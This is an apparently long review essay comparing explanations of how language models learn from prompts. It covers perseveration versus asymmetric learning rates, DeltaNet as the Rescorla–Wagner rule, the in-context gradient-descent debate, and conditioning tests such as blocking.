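The same habit of repeating choices can explain Claude's other results. The habit adds to the effect of a loss on the machine Claude didn't choose, which is a reason to stay, and works against the effect of a win there, which is a reason to switch. Fitting an equation that leaves out the habit will therefore give a higher learning rate for the other machine's losses than for its wins. When someone else plays, Claude has no choice of its own to repeat, so if the habit applies only to its own choices, the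 asymmetry should disappear, as it did.

Longer histories can separate the two explanations. After a win and then a loss on the same machine, the player with the habit repeats the choice with probability 0.53, and the optimist with probability 0.69. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, used such differences by fitting a hybrid equation that allows both unequal rates and repetition. They simulated players with equal rates of 0.5 and a strong habit. Fitting the equation without a habit term wrongly gave unequal rates, including the reversal for unchosen options. Fitting the hybrid largely removed this error.

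The opposite mistake is also possible. When simulated players had unequal learning rates and no habit, fitting an equation that included a habit but not unequal rates wrongly indicated that they had a habit.

In their own experiment, with 143 people in each condition, the apparent optimism disappeared once the equation included a habit that built up over many choices. A habit based only on the latest choice wasn't enough to remove it. Of the two older datasets they reanalysed, one also seemed to reflect mostly repetition. In the other, people learned more from bad surprises than from good ones, and this difference remained with the habit in the equation.

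Stefano Palminteri, who with colleagues had earlier reported the confirmation bias in people, replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which analyzed nine experiments with 363 people. Adding a gradual habit to the model made the bias smaller, but the bias remained clear in most of the experiments and in the combined data.

Even the hybrid equation can find a bias that isn't there. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration*, fitted people's choices with equal learning rates and a habit, then used those fits to simulate players with no confirmation bias. When fitted to the simulated choices, the hybrid equation still found a bias in nearly all of ten experiments. This happens partly because each person makes too few choices, and partly because the usual fitting method assumes in advance that habits are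 weak and so attributes some of the repetition to unequal learning rates. When Vidal-Perez and colleagues compared the bias in real people with the false bias in the simulations, several earlier findings no longer held up, but the combined evidence still favoured some real asymmetry.

For people, the best current answer is probably a mixture of both. For language models the question is more open, because neither Schubert and colleagues nor Wang, Ward and Zhang included a repetition term. Hayes and colleagues included a preference for the first machine listed, but they shuffled the order on every trial, so this term can't stand in for repetition. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could explain their pattern. They say that no experimental evidence in people supports the rival explanations, but Sugawara and Katahira had already published some.

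A habit is easy to test for directly in a language model, because a researcher can write the model's history of plays. Suppose the prompt lists a win and then a loss on machine A, followed by a win and then a loss on machine B, all described as the model's own plays. A and B end up with equal values whatever the two learning rates are, so the equation without a habit predicts no preference. A player with the habit in the table would choose B 62% of the time. The researcher would also have to swap the machines' letters, and run a version in which someone else made the plays to separate a habit from a preference for whatever the prompt mentioned last.

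*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) did include repetition. People and many current language models looked for the one button out of four that usually turned red. On some rounds the researchers blocked the player's preferred button, which helps to distinguish a choice based on evidence from mere persistence. Their equation combined Bayesian updating with a term for repeating the latest choice. This term was largest in several of the weaker models, and it tended to shrink when a model reasoned at length before choosing. The task had no payouts and the equation had no learning rates, so the study doesn't settle what Claude was doing, but it does show that repetition is part of some language models' behaviour.

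### Working memory and habit in people

Like repetition, remembering the right answers can pass for gradual learning. In a task Anne Collins and Michael Frank published in 2012, people learn which of three keys goes with each picture in a block of two to six pictures. The usual equation gives each picture its own values, so adding pictures shouldn't slow learning about any one of them, but it does. When there are two or three pictures, people can remember the right keys, and a researcher who fits the usual equation will mistake good memory for a high learning rate.

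Collins and Frank concluded that people combine this working memory with slower learning from reward. But in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) analysed seven datasets from 594 people and found a different pattern. Someone who learns from errors should become less likely to repeat a wrong key press. When they had six pictures to learn, people mostly failed to do this, and in two datasets they eventually tended to repeat their mistakes. The best explanation combined working memory with a habit, in which pressing a key for a picture made a person more likely to press it for that picture again, whether it was right or wrong.

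On its own, this habit learns nothing useful. But if working memory leads a person to press the right key often enough, the habit strengthens that key most. Collins simulated this combination on a task with two slot machines and found that the habit came to favour the better machine, much as reward learning would. The combined system's choices are sensible and appear to change gradually, even though its slow component never uses a prediction error.

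Collins doesn't rule out reward learning altogether. It may contribute little in these tasks and more in others, and some version that the analysis didn't include might explain the errors. But other work also finds memory where there seemed to be error correction. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a rule for the chosen option in a four-option slot-machine dataset that at first looked like gradual error correction. Replacing the old value with the latest payout worked just as well. The Rescorla–Wagner equation does the same thing when the learning rate is 1, because $V + 1 \times (r - V) = r$. A high fitted rate, such as Claude's 0.87 for good surprises, could therefore reflect memory of the last win.

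This possibility is more serious for a language model than for a person. People have limited memory, so they have some reason to compress many past payouts into a running value. Claude had every earlier play in its prompt, so it could have counted wins, looked up the latest payout or continued a pattern in the list of machine names. Adding more machines may therefore not reveal the role of memory the way it does in people.

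### What the usual checks can rule out

Ostwald and colleagues ran two of the usual checks on their button study. One was parameter recovery, which means simulating players with known learning rates and seeing whether the fitted rates match. If they don't, that is a good reason to distrust the estimates. Guiomar and colleagues found that most of their parameters recovered well, but the memory parameter was unreliable for players who chose almost at random. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that the standard method underestimated the strength of habits and overestimated confirmation bias.

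Successful parameter recovery proves much less, because the simulated players follow the equation by design. Fitting an equation with two learning rates and no habit term could recover both rates perfectly from players simulated with that equation, and still give estimates of 0.83 and 0.17 for the player in the table, whose rates are both 0.5. Schubert and colleagues report no parameter recovery, but even perfect recovery would not have solved this problem.

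Model recovery simulates choices from a known equation and tests whether the comparison picks that equation. Collins used it to find that a common score, the Bayesian information criterion, penalised complex equations too heavily in the picture task.

But model recovery tests only the candidates that researchers include. Schubert and colleagues gave the equation with two learning rates an average probability of 0.93, assuming that either it or the equation with one rate was correct. If Claude has a habit, both equations are wrong, but the one with two rates would probably still score higher because it can reproduce the habit's effects.

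Another check is to generate choices from the fitted equation and compare them with the original player's. In Collins's data, several versions with reward learning produced roughly the right learning curves but repeated earlier mistakes too rarely. For the planets, the same check should show the difference between switching after a quarter of failures and switching after 3%. Wang, Ward and Zhang generated choices from their fitted equation for this purpose but don't report how they compared with the real ones.

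An equation that passes this test has reproduced the patterns that the researcher chose to compare. Guiomar and colleagues' equation did well, with a median error of about three percentage points in how its choices followed the evidence. A different procedure could produce the same patterns, so they also used the equation to decide what to look for inside gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. In one example game, the evidence first favoured button C and then button A. When the model reasoned at length, its activity moved from the region associated with choosing C to the one associated with choosing A. With little reasoning, its activity stayed near the C region, as the fitted equation had predicted. Guiomar and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

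Other researchers have searched Llama's activity for temporal-difference errors, a kind of prediction error used in reinforcement learning. Fitted learning rates could make such searches more specific. If Claude really learned from good and bad surprises at rates of 0.87 and 0.10, some value in its layers should change a lot after a line reporting a surprising win and very little after one reporting a surprising loss. If Claude instead learned equally from both and had a habit of repeating its choices, the value should change by the same fraction of the error in each case, and a separate signal should track which machine it had been choosing.

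## Whether attention can carry out an error-correcting update

Some language models have layers designed to run the Rescorla–Wagner equation. Others, including the small models that Wang and colleagues tested on mixed prompts, have only softmax attention, which has no such rule. A stack of softmax layers might still correct errors indirectly. Several researchers have proved that transformers can do something like this, but researchers still disagree about whether ordinary language models do.

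### Attention as a memory

Linear attention is a simpler relative of softmax attention. It skips the exponentiation and the division by the total. The layer multiplies each earlier token's value by the match between that token's key and the current query, then adds up the results. With keys, values and queries written as rows of numbers, this is

$$\sum_i (q\,k_i^\top)\,v_i = q\,\Big(\sum_i k_i^\top v_i\Big).$$

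The bracket on the right doesn't involve the query, so the layer can build it up as it reads and doesn't have to keep the tokens themselves. The bracket is a matrix of fixed size, $S$, which serves as a memory. The layer reads it by multiplying it by a query, and writes to it once per token:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t$$

In the prompt about shrimp and peaches, suppose each line is one token. The key has one entry per food, which is 1 if the patient ate it and 0 if not, and the value is 1 for a rash. $S$ then holds two numbers, which count how often each food came with a rash. After eight lines with shrimp alone and eight with both foods, the counts are 16 for shrimp and 8 for peaches. The count for peaches would be 8 even without the first eight lines, because this rule records only co-occurrence.

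DeltaNet, an architecture that goes back to work by Schlag and colleagues in 2021, changes what the layer writes. It first uses the key to read out what the memory already predicts, and then stores only the difference between the value and that prediction:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t^\top (v_t - k_t S_{t-1})$$

*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) proves that this update is the Rescorla–Wagner rule by substituting a key that marks which cues are present and a value of $\lambda$. Then $k_t S_{t-1}$ is the sum of the stored strengths of the cues present, $\Sigma V$, and the strength of each of those cues changes by $\beta_t(\lambda - \Sigma V)$. An absent cue has a zero in the key, so its strength stays the same. With $\beta_t = 0.3$, shrimp has a strength of 0.97 and peaches 0.03 after the sixteen lines, as in the original equation.

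The match extends to salience. If a cue's entry in the key is $x_i$ instead of 1, its contribution to the prediction is $x_i$ times its stored number, and that contribution changes by $\beta_t x_i^2(\lambda - \Sigma V)$. Doubling a cue's entry therefore quadruples its salience. If the value has many entries, each column of $S$ is a separate Rescorla–Wagner model that predicts one entry.

### Limits of the identity

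The identity is exact, but it applies to one layer and one token at a time. In a real prompt, "shrimp", "peaches" and "rash" are separate tokens. The two foods can share an error only if earlier layers have gathered both foods and the outcome into one token's vector, and the layer's weights turn that vector into a suitable key and value. Qiao's small trained models avoided this problem because each input token already combined a cue with its outcome. But the key for two cues together was still only roughly the sum of their separate keys (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction). The keys for different cues also overlapped (0.22), so updating on one cue slightly changed the prediction for another.

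A DeltaNet layer always computes a prediction error, which is the difference between a value vector and the memory's prediction of that vector. But training determines what the value vectors represent, so the error might have nothing to do with rashes.

Newer versions add forgetting. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole memory by a factor between 0 and 1 before each write, and Qiao notes that its update reduces to the Rescorla–Wagner rule only when that factor is 1. With a factor of 0.9 and $\beta_t$ at 0.3, the strength of a cue that is always followed by the outcome levels off at 0.81 instead of 1. Absent cues also lose a tenth of their strength with every token.

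Softmax attention has no write rule. It exponentiates each match between query and key before summing, so the query can't be factored out of the sum as it can in linear attention. The layer therefore has to keep every key and value, and it adds each new token's key and value to the list. It has no stored prediction to subtract from the new value. If a softmax model follows the Rescorla–Wagner equation, the subtraction has to happen somewhere else, probably over several layers.

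### Gradient descent from layer to layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how that could work. Their model received a set of examples, each a token with an input $x_j$ and a target $y_j$ side by side, and had to predict the target for a new input. One step of gradient descent on a linear model $Wx$ changes its weights by

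$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} (y_j - W x_j)\,x_j^\top.$$

The bracket is a prediction error, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. The delta rule is this step taken on a single example. Von Oswald and colleagues found weights for a linear attention layer that make its output match one such step. The transformer's own weights stay fixed while the layer subtracts from each target the part that the step accounts for. It passes the remainder to the next layer, so several layers take several steps.

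They then trained linear attention models on random regression problems, typically with ten examples each. A trained single layer performed identically to one step of gradient descent. Its weights also matched the hand-built ones, apart from rescalings that don't affect the output, and averaging the two sets of weights left performance unchanged. For these small models, this is much better evidence of mechanism than a fitted curve. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) showed theoretically that the best possible weights carry out one step of gradient descent with preconditioning, which rescales the step.

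But a single step corrects no errors if $W$ starts at zero, as it approximately did in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments. The error $y_j - Wx_j$ is then just $y_j$, so the layer multiplies each target by its input and adds up the results, which is the co-occurrence rule. On the sixteen lines about shrimp and peaches, with $\eta$ at 0.5, one step gives shrimp a weight of 0.50 and peaches a weight of 0.25. Peaches would get the same weight if the first eight lines had been about some other food.

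Errors start to matter at the second layer. After twenty steps, shrimp is at 0.96 and peaches at 0.06, which looks like Kamin's result. But every step uses all sixteen lines at once, so their order makes no difference, whereas in the Rescorla–Wagner model it does. A network that worked this way would solve the same problem by different steps.

Language models are a little closer to the Rescorla–Wagner equation than this suggests, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that under this restriction the construction becomes online gradient descent, which processes the examples one at a time. Its step size doesn't shrink, so it may never settle on the best solution. That equation also processes trials one at a time, with a fixed learning rate.

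### From regression models to language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the claim for models trained on ordinary text. They started from a linear layer that has been trained by gradient descent. Its output for a new input $x$ is

$$W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x),$$

where $e_i$ is an error signal from past example *i*. The sum has the form of linear attention, with past inputs as keys and errors as values. Dai and colleagues then ran the argument backwards. They dropped the softmax from GPT's attention, treated its values as "meta-gradients", and concluded that learning from a prompt is a kind of implicit fine-tuning.

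This argument doesn't work in reverse. Errors can serve as values in attention, but a value can be any vector the layer computes from a token, and the derivation doesn't require it to be the difference between an outcome and a prediction.

Dai and colleagues also ran experiments on GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, comparing learning from examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same examples across six classification tasks. On average, examples in the prompt also corrected more than 85% of the answers that fine-tuning had corrected. The two methods changed the attention layers' outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average similarities of 0.186 and 0.225 for the two models, compared with roughly zero for random changes.

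Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in that last comparison. Dai and colleagues had scaled the vectors to the same length before taking differences, and Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated random changes can then have a similarity of 0.25. They repeated the test without the scaling on the smaller model, using a copy with random weights as a baseline. The random network did at least as well as the trained one on four of five datasets, even though it can't learn from examples. On a corrected measure of attention patterns, the trained model did better on three of the five, so some of the similarity remained.

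They also pointed out that in fine-tuning, the update to an early layer depends on the layers after it, whereas when a model reads a prompt, each layer has only the output of the layers before it. A version of gradient descent with this same limit resembled in-context learning more closely, raising the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected to this whole line of work because showing that some weights make a transformer do gradient descent doesn't show that training on ordinary text produces such weights. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their models only on sequences of inputs and targets from regression problems, which rewards this kind of algorithm, whereas text from the web is much more varied.

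One of Shen and colleagues' weaker arguments is about how many zeros the matrices contain. They calculate that at the size of LLaMA-7B, a Meta model, the hand-built query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, and find that the model's real matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. But in a different coordinate system, the matrices for the same computation would have few zeros, just as the scrambled network could follow the Rescorla–Wagner equation while storing only sums and differences.

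Shen and colleagues' argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever order the examples come in, but LLaMA-7B's output changed when they shuffled eight examples in its prompt. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can take the examples one at a time, which makes order matter. Shen and colleagues had also tested such variants, and found that LLaMA-7B was still considerably more sensitive to order. This result doesn't count against the Rescorla–Wagner rule in particular, since the rule also predicts order effects, but they would have to match the ones seen in the model.

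Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to eight examples, updating either the whole model or only the value weights of one layer. They compared the fine-tuned model's ten most probable next tokens with those the original model gave when the examples were in its prompt. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. This is good evidence that in-context learning isn't equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against gradient descent on some small model encoded in the network's activity, because they couldn't test every such model.

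### The dispute since 2025

*High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review from May 2026, describes the idea that each layer takes one step of gradient descent as "still-debated". Newer mathematical results haven't settled the debate, partly because they are so general.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as a small change to the weights that follow the attention layer. The result covers softmax attention and holds even for a network with random weights. They also write the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent. But they say that this equivalent computation is "never performed on the hardware", and that any series of additive changes can be written this way. If a weight goes from 2 to 5, someone can define the loss as $-3W$, which has a gradient of −3, and call the change one step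 of gradient descent. Because this description fits every possible change, it can't be evidence for error correction.

Other proofs show that attention could run different algorithms. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, construct weights that imitate a reinforcement learning method when the prompt contains scored examples, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may learn kernel gradient descent, a version of gradient descent that works with similarities between examples. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, cite evidence from Fu and colleagues that transformers trained on regression behave more like Newton's method, which uses both the slope and the curvature of the error and reaches the answer much faster. So even in the simplest setting,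 researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers learn. Because attention can imitate several algorithms, its ability to imitate the Rescorla–Wagner rule is weaker evidence that models use that rule.

Language models trained on text show some behavioural evidence of error correction. They tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just read, and Zhou and colleagues argued in 2025 that this effect is larger when the structure is unusual for the verb, as it should be if bigger errors cause bigger updates. In a follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) extracted vectors from Llama models that reproduce the reuse effect when added to the models' activity. The vectors contained something like an error signal, but that signal didn't drive the models' later choices.

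### Using a prompt without computing an error

The best-known mechanism of in-context learning, the induction head, does not use prediction error. It is an attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer) that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a prompt contains "peaches: rash" and later "peaches:" again. A head in an early layer adds information about the preceding text to each token's vector, so the vector for "rash" contains the information that "peaches" came before it. At the second "peaches", the induction head in a later layer gives most of its weight to tokens whose vectors contain that information, and copies "rash" into the prediction. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes this as pattern matching and retrieval. If eight lines pair peaches with a rash, the head will favour "rash" for peaches regardless of what the prompt said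 about shrimp.

Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of gradient descent. The early head puts a cue and its outcome into one vector, and the later head adds up outcomes according to how well their cues match the query. This resembles one step of gradient descent from zero. That step involves no error correction, so an induction head could count as gradient descent in this sense without being any closer to the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

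Larger models seem to depend more on function-vector heads. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. *When Context Sticks* cites a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that these heads mattered most for learning from a few examples, and that induction heads may be a precursor to them during training. Recognising a familiar task from its examples doesn't require computing a prediction error either.

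Narnoli and Surdeanu compared retrieval with gradient descent more directly. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B up to 30 labelled examples, chosen for their similarity to each test item. They gave the same examples to two simple classifiers, one that took a majority vote of the labels and another, logistic regression, that learned by gradient descent. When the examples were relevant, the language models agreed with both classifiers, slightly more with the majority vote. This is weak evidence for retrieval, because all five systems were right about 88% of the time on one set of news stories and would often have agreed whatever their mechanisms were.

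The effect of repeating examples may be more informative. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned artificial languages from examples, and they did worse when the examples were repeated in the prompt but not when they were repeated in fine-tuning. A learner that corrects errors should usually improve with each repetition until its error is gone. The paper attributes the decline to repeats using up space in the prompt, but lost space alone wouldn't make a model do worse than when it saw each example once.

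### Same curve, different layers

Several large models now mix softmax attention with some form of linear attention. Qiao lists three from 2025. Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Linear uses a related design, so both have layers that correct errors. MiniMax-01 uses lightning attention, which stores co-occurrences and gradually weakens them.

With a single cue, a layer with a fading memory can produce the same learning curve as a layer that uses the delta rule. Suppose the fading memory keeps 70% of its contents at each step and adds 0.3 times the new key and value. If every line pairs shrimp with a rash, the stored strength rises exactly as it does under the delta rule with a rate of 0.3. The two rules give different results in Kamin's design, where only the delta rule produces blocking.

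In a hybrid model, then, part of the claim about mechanism is true by design, because some layers compute a prediction error and use it to update a memory. But the model's answer about peaches may not depend on those layers, since the softmax layers still have access to all sixteen lines and could produce the answer by retrieval. Qiao derives predictions that could distinguish these two possibilities and tests them on models with one or two layers, but not on full-scale hybrids.

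The answer could therefore differ even between models from one developer. Qwen2, which Wang and colleagues tested, uses only softmax attention. If Qwen2 and Qwen3-Next had the same fitted learning rate, Qwen3-Next's might come from revising a stored prediction with each token, while Qwen2's might come from averaging over the passages in its prompt.

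## Conditioning experiments that tell learning rules apart

The main theories of conditioning all predict a learning curve that rises quickly and then levels off, so psychologists couldn't choose between the theories by collecting more curves. They made more progress by changing what a rat learned about other cues, as Kamin did with blocking. The same experimental designs work on networks, because a researcher only has to control the inputs and measure the response.

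### Six procedures and four rules

In psychologists' shorthand, A+ is a trial on which cue A comes with the outcome, A− is a trial with A and no outcome, and AB+ is a trial with both cues and the outcome. The table compares four rules:

- Error correction is the Rescorla–Wagner equation.
- Co-occurrence adds the same amount every time a cue and an outcome appear together.
- Exact least squares finds the strengths that best fit all the trials so far. A recent kind of layer called MesaNet does this at every token.
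- Softmax averaging keeps every trial and averages the outcomes of those that included the tested cue.

The numbers assume eight trials in each phase, an outcome worth 1 and a learning rate of 0.3.

| Procedure | Error correction | Co-occurrence | Exact least squares | Softmax averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking: A+, then AB+; test B | 0.03, against 0.50 without the A+ trials | A+ trials make no difference | 0, against 0.50 | A+ trials make no difference |
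| Overshadowing: AB+; test B | 0.50, against 0.94 after B+ | A makes no difference | 0.50, against 1 | A makes no difference |
| Backward blocking: AB+, then A+; test B | Stays at 0.50 | No change | Falls from 0.50 to 0 | No change |
| Extinction: A+, then A−; test A | Falls from 0.94 to 0.05 | No change | Falls from 1 to 0.50 | Falls from 1 to 0.50 |
| Re-pairing: A with outcome U, then A with outcome W; share of the first association left | 6% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
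| Context renewal: A+ in place X, A− in place Y; test A in X | Returns, but only through the strengths of X and Y | Never fell | Returns, but only through the strengths of X and Y | Can return further, because the trials from X are still stored |

Backward blocking reverses the phases of Kamin's experiment, so A and B are trained together before A is trained alone. It shows whether a network follows the Rescorla–Wagner equation or only solves the same problem. DeltaNet and MesaNet both reduce the same squared error, but Qiao proves that the later trials with A alone lower B's strength in MesaNet and never in DeltaNet, provided the keys for A and B don't overlap. If the keys overlap, B gets stronger in DeltaNet because part of each update for A is also added to B. With a cosine similarity of 0.3 between the keys, B's strength rises from 0.50 to 0.64.

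Overshadowing is greater when one cue is much more intense than the other. In a simulation with A three times as intense as B, error correction gave B 13.5% of the strength it would have gained alone. B gained 99% under co-occurrence and 100% under softmax.

The Rescorla–Wagner equation predicts a kind of context renewal if the place counts as a cue, so renewal alone doesn't rule it out. Suppose a rat learns about A in place X until A and X each have a strength of 0.50. In place Y, where no outcome follows, A falls to 0.25 and Y to −0.25. Back in X, the total is 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75, so the rat responds again. To test for anything beyond this, Qiao subtracts the response to a new cue in each place from the response to A there. This leaves 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 in X and 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 in Y. Any rule that only adds up fixed strengths gives the same result in both places. If the results differ,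 the system has kept the two phases separate, as softmax attention can by giving most weight to trials that match both the cue and the place.

### Do the differences survive training?

The table describes the learning rules alone, but a trained network also has weights that turn its inputs into keys and values, and these weights might hide the differences between the rules. Qiao trained networks with one or two attention layers on a generic memory task. Each list paired 4 to 16 random cues with random outcomes, and the network had to recall the outcome for one of the cues. The training included no conditioning procedures. Qiao then presented the procedures to the trained networks as lists and measured the outputs.

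Testing B alone is a poor way to measure blocking in these networks, because the test scores the direction of the output, and even a weak association can point the output the right way. Qiao therefore also used a summation test, in which the network learned that another cue, G, went with a different outcome and was then given B and G together. The output should point towards G's outcome if B's association is weak, and should be a mixture of the two outcomes if it is strong.

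| One-layer networks | DeltaNet | Co-occurrence | Softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking on the summation test (0 is none) | 0.259 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| First association kept after re-pairing | 0.065 | 0.689 | 0.676 |
| Response lost in extinction | 13.9% | 0.3% | 94.2% |

Only the error-correcting networks showed much blocking, and networks with two layers gave almost the same scores. How blocking grew with the number of A+ trials is better evidence than its size. One A+ trial produced 66% as much blocking as four did, and two produced 90%. The equation predicts about 70% and 91% at the learning rate the networks had acquired. Extra A+ trials made hardly any difference in the softmax and co-occurrence networks.

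DeltaNet also behaved as predicted in re-pairing, replacing the old outcome almost completely. The other two networks blended the old and new outcomes. An equal mixture of two perpendicular vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, which probably explains why both scores are close to 0.7 and why the co-occurrence network didn't score 1.

Softmax networks showed renewal of 38.8% with one layer and 43.8% with two, beyond what adding up strengths would give. Of 21 error-correcting networks, 18 showed no such renewal. The three exceptions were among those that had lost the most in extinction.

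Someone who used extinction alone to identify the rule inside these trained networks would have mistaken each rule for the other. Under the bare rules, error correction should lose nearly everything and softmax half, but in the trained networks softmax lost far more than DeltaNet. Most of DeltaNet's loss wasn't due to extinction, since it lost 9.3% when unrelated pairs replaced the A− trials. DeltaNet may have learned to store very little for a blank outcome, because blank outcomes appeared only at the question during training. The softmax result also depended on the cues' numerical code. In networks trained with a different code, softmax lost only 3% to 5%.

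Blocking in the trained networks was also well below the derived value. After eight A+ trials at a learning rate of 0.3, the bare rule leaves B 94.2% weaker than in the control condition, a blocking score of 0.942. The learning rates inside the trained networks would give 0.956, so they don't explain the shortfall. The main reason is that DeltaNet scales all its keys to the same length. The joint key for A and B is therefore no longer than A's key alone, so A supplies only 0.71 of its usual prediction. Even if A alone predicts the outcome perfectly, B can still gain strength from the missing 0.29. The joint key also isn't quite the sum of the separate keys. With these effects included, the score inside the attention heads is 0.466. The layers after attention and the choice of measure reduce it to 0.083 when B is tested alone. The summation test has its own scale, so its score of 0.259 doesn't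 mean that the networks showed a quarter of the predicted blocking.

These networks are tiny, and their inputs are lists of numbers rather than words. Qiao didn't run the procedures on any large pretrained model. But the theory predicts that in hybrids such as Qwen3-Next, whose Gated DeltaNet layers lose a little of their memory with every token, the blocking score will fall as AB+ trials are added. Under the plain rule, the number of AB+ trials has no effect on the score. If the layer keeps 90% of its memory at each step, the score falls from 0.71 after one AB+ trial to 0.16 after sixteen, because the memory of A fades while the layer keeps learning about B.

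Passing these tests would identify a family of learning rules rather than a single equation. *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2024) describes a network in which each neuron compares its firing rate with a prediction from its other inputs, and surprise sets how fast the whole network learns. The network shows blocking, overshadowing and extinction. It also relearns a lost association faster than it first learned it, which the Rescorla–Wagner model with a single cue does not predict.

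### Conditioning tasks for pretrained language models

Nobody seems to have published a blocking test on a large pretrained language model. Researchers have given such models several related tasks, but the designs can't distinguish the four rules.

The simplest experiment repeats one pair of items. In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) repeated an arbitrary pair of tokens in a prompt and then gave the first token alone. Six open models learned to predict the second token with 90% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 repetitions in Llama-2-7B and after about 3,000 in Mistral-7B. The Rescorla–Wagner equation can't produce this decline, because under it a cue that is always followed by the outcome never loses strength. But Kolling and colleagues don't know what causes the decline, and a limit on how well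 a model handles long repetitive prompts could mask whatever learning rule it follows. The rise before the decline fits all four rules, because the experiment has only one cue.

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitMemBench*, wrote 100 test items that they call classical conditioning, none of which has competing cues. In a typical item, a tool fails whenever a certain keyword comes up. After two turns of unrelated conversation, the keyword returns, and the language model passes if its first response avoids the tool. DeepSeek-R1 did best of the 17 models, passing 69.7% of the items, while GPT-5 passed 64.0% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 41.7%. Five doctoral students passed all of them. Some of the models' failures look more like choices about how to help than failures to learn. Models preferred a directory that had worked before 72% of the time, but avoided jargon after a user had seemed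 confused by it only 4% of the time.

Tests of causal judgment come closer. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models lists of 20 to 100 patients, some of whom took a drug and some of whom recovered. The recovery rate was the same with and without the drug, so the drug had no effect. On a scale up to 100, GPT-4o-Mini rated the drug's effectiveness at 75.7 on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 40.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 33.1. The correct answer was zero, which Gemini gave 20.5% of the time, Claude 4.6% of the time and GPT-4o-Mini never.

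People make the same mistake, and the equation can account for it. If the hospital counts as a cue that is always present, the drug gains some strength in the early trials and loses it only as the hospital comes to predict the recoveries. But softmax averaging also produces this mistake. Suppose 40% of patients recover whether or not they take the drug. The average outcome on the lines that mention the drug is then 0.40, and a model that reported this average would rate the drug at 40. A co-occurrence rule would also rate it above zero, because it counts only the patients who took the drug and recovered.

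Varying the recovery rate of untreated patients would distinguish these accounts. If 40% of treated patients recover in every condition, the average over the lines for treated patients stays at 40, while the equation's estimate should fall as more untreated patients recover. Carro and colleagues tested only drugs that had no effect, so their results can't show whether the ratings follow the evidence at all. They also acknowledge that the models may simply avoid the ends of a rating scale, and they didn't vary the order of the patients, which affects the equation's estimate.

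Other experiments use a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which language models reliably worked out the rule when any one object was enough, but failed when two were needed together. The basic Rescorla–Wagner model has the same limitation. If A alone and B alone do nothing, both strengths should be near zero, so their sum can't be 1. But adults share this bias, so a language model could have learned it from human writing.

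Effects of surprise are also ambiguous. For example, Zhou and colleagues took the stronger reuse of unexpected sentence structures as a sign of error correction. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) had already found this pattern in language models. A recent experiment on people shows why such a pattern doesn't prove error correction. In the inverse base-rate effect, people learn that two symptoms indicate a common disease and that one of those symptoms plus a new one indicates a rare disease. When the two distinctive symptoms then appear together, people tend to choose the rare disease. The leading theories attribute this to prediction error. In *Errorless Irrationality*, Dome and Wills (2026) removed the feedback on people's guesses, and then the disease labels as well, and the effect persisted. Their own theory still includes feedback, which the learner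 generates internally by completing familiar patterns, but the experiment shows that the effect doesn't require an outcome that corrects a guess.

### When the equation fails in animals

In *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner Model*, Miller, Barnet and Grahame (1995) noted that researchers had begun to judge neural networks by whether they were equivalent to the Rescorla–Wagner model. After reviewing the model's successes and failures, Miller and colleagues concluded that it had stimulated good research, but that this didn't make it "correct" or make its predictions a useful test of other models.

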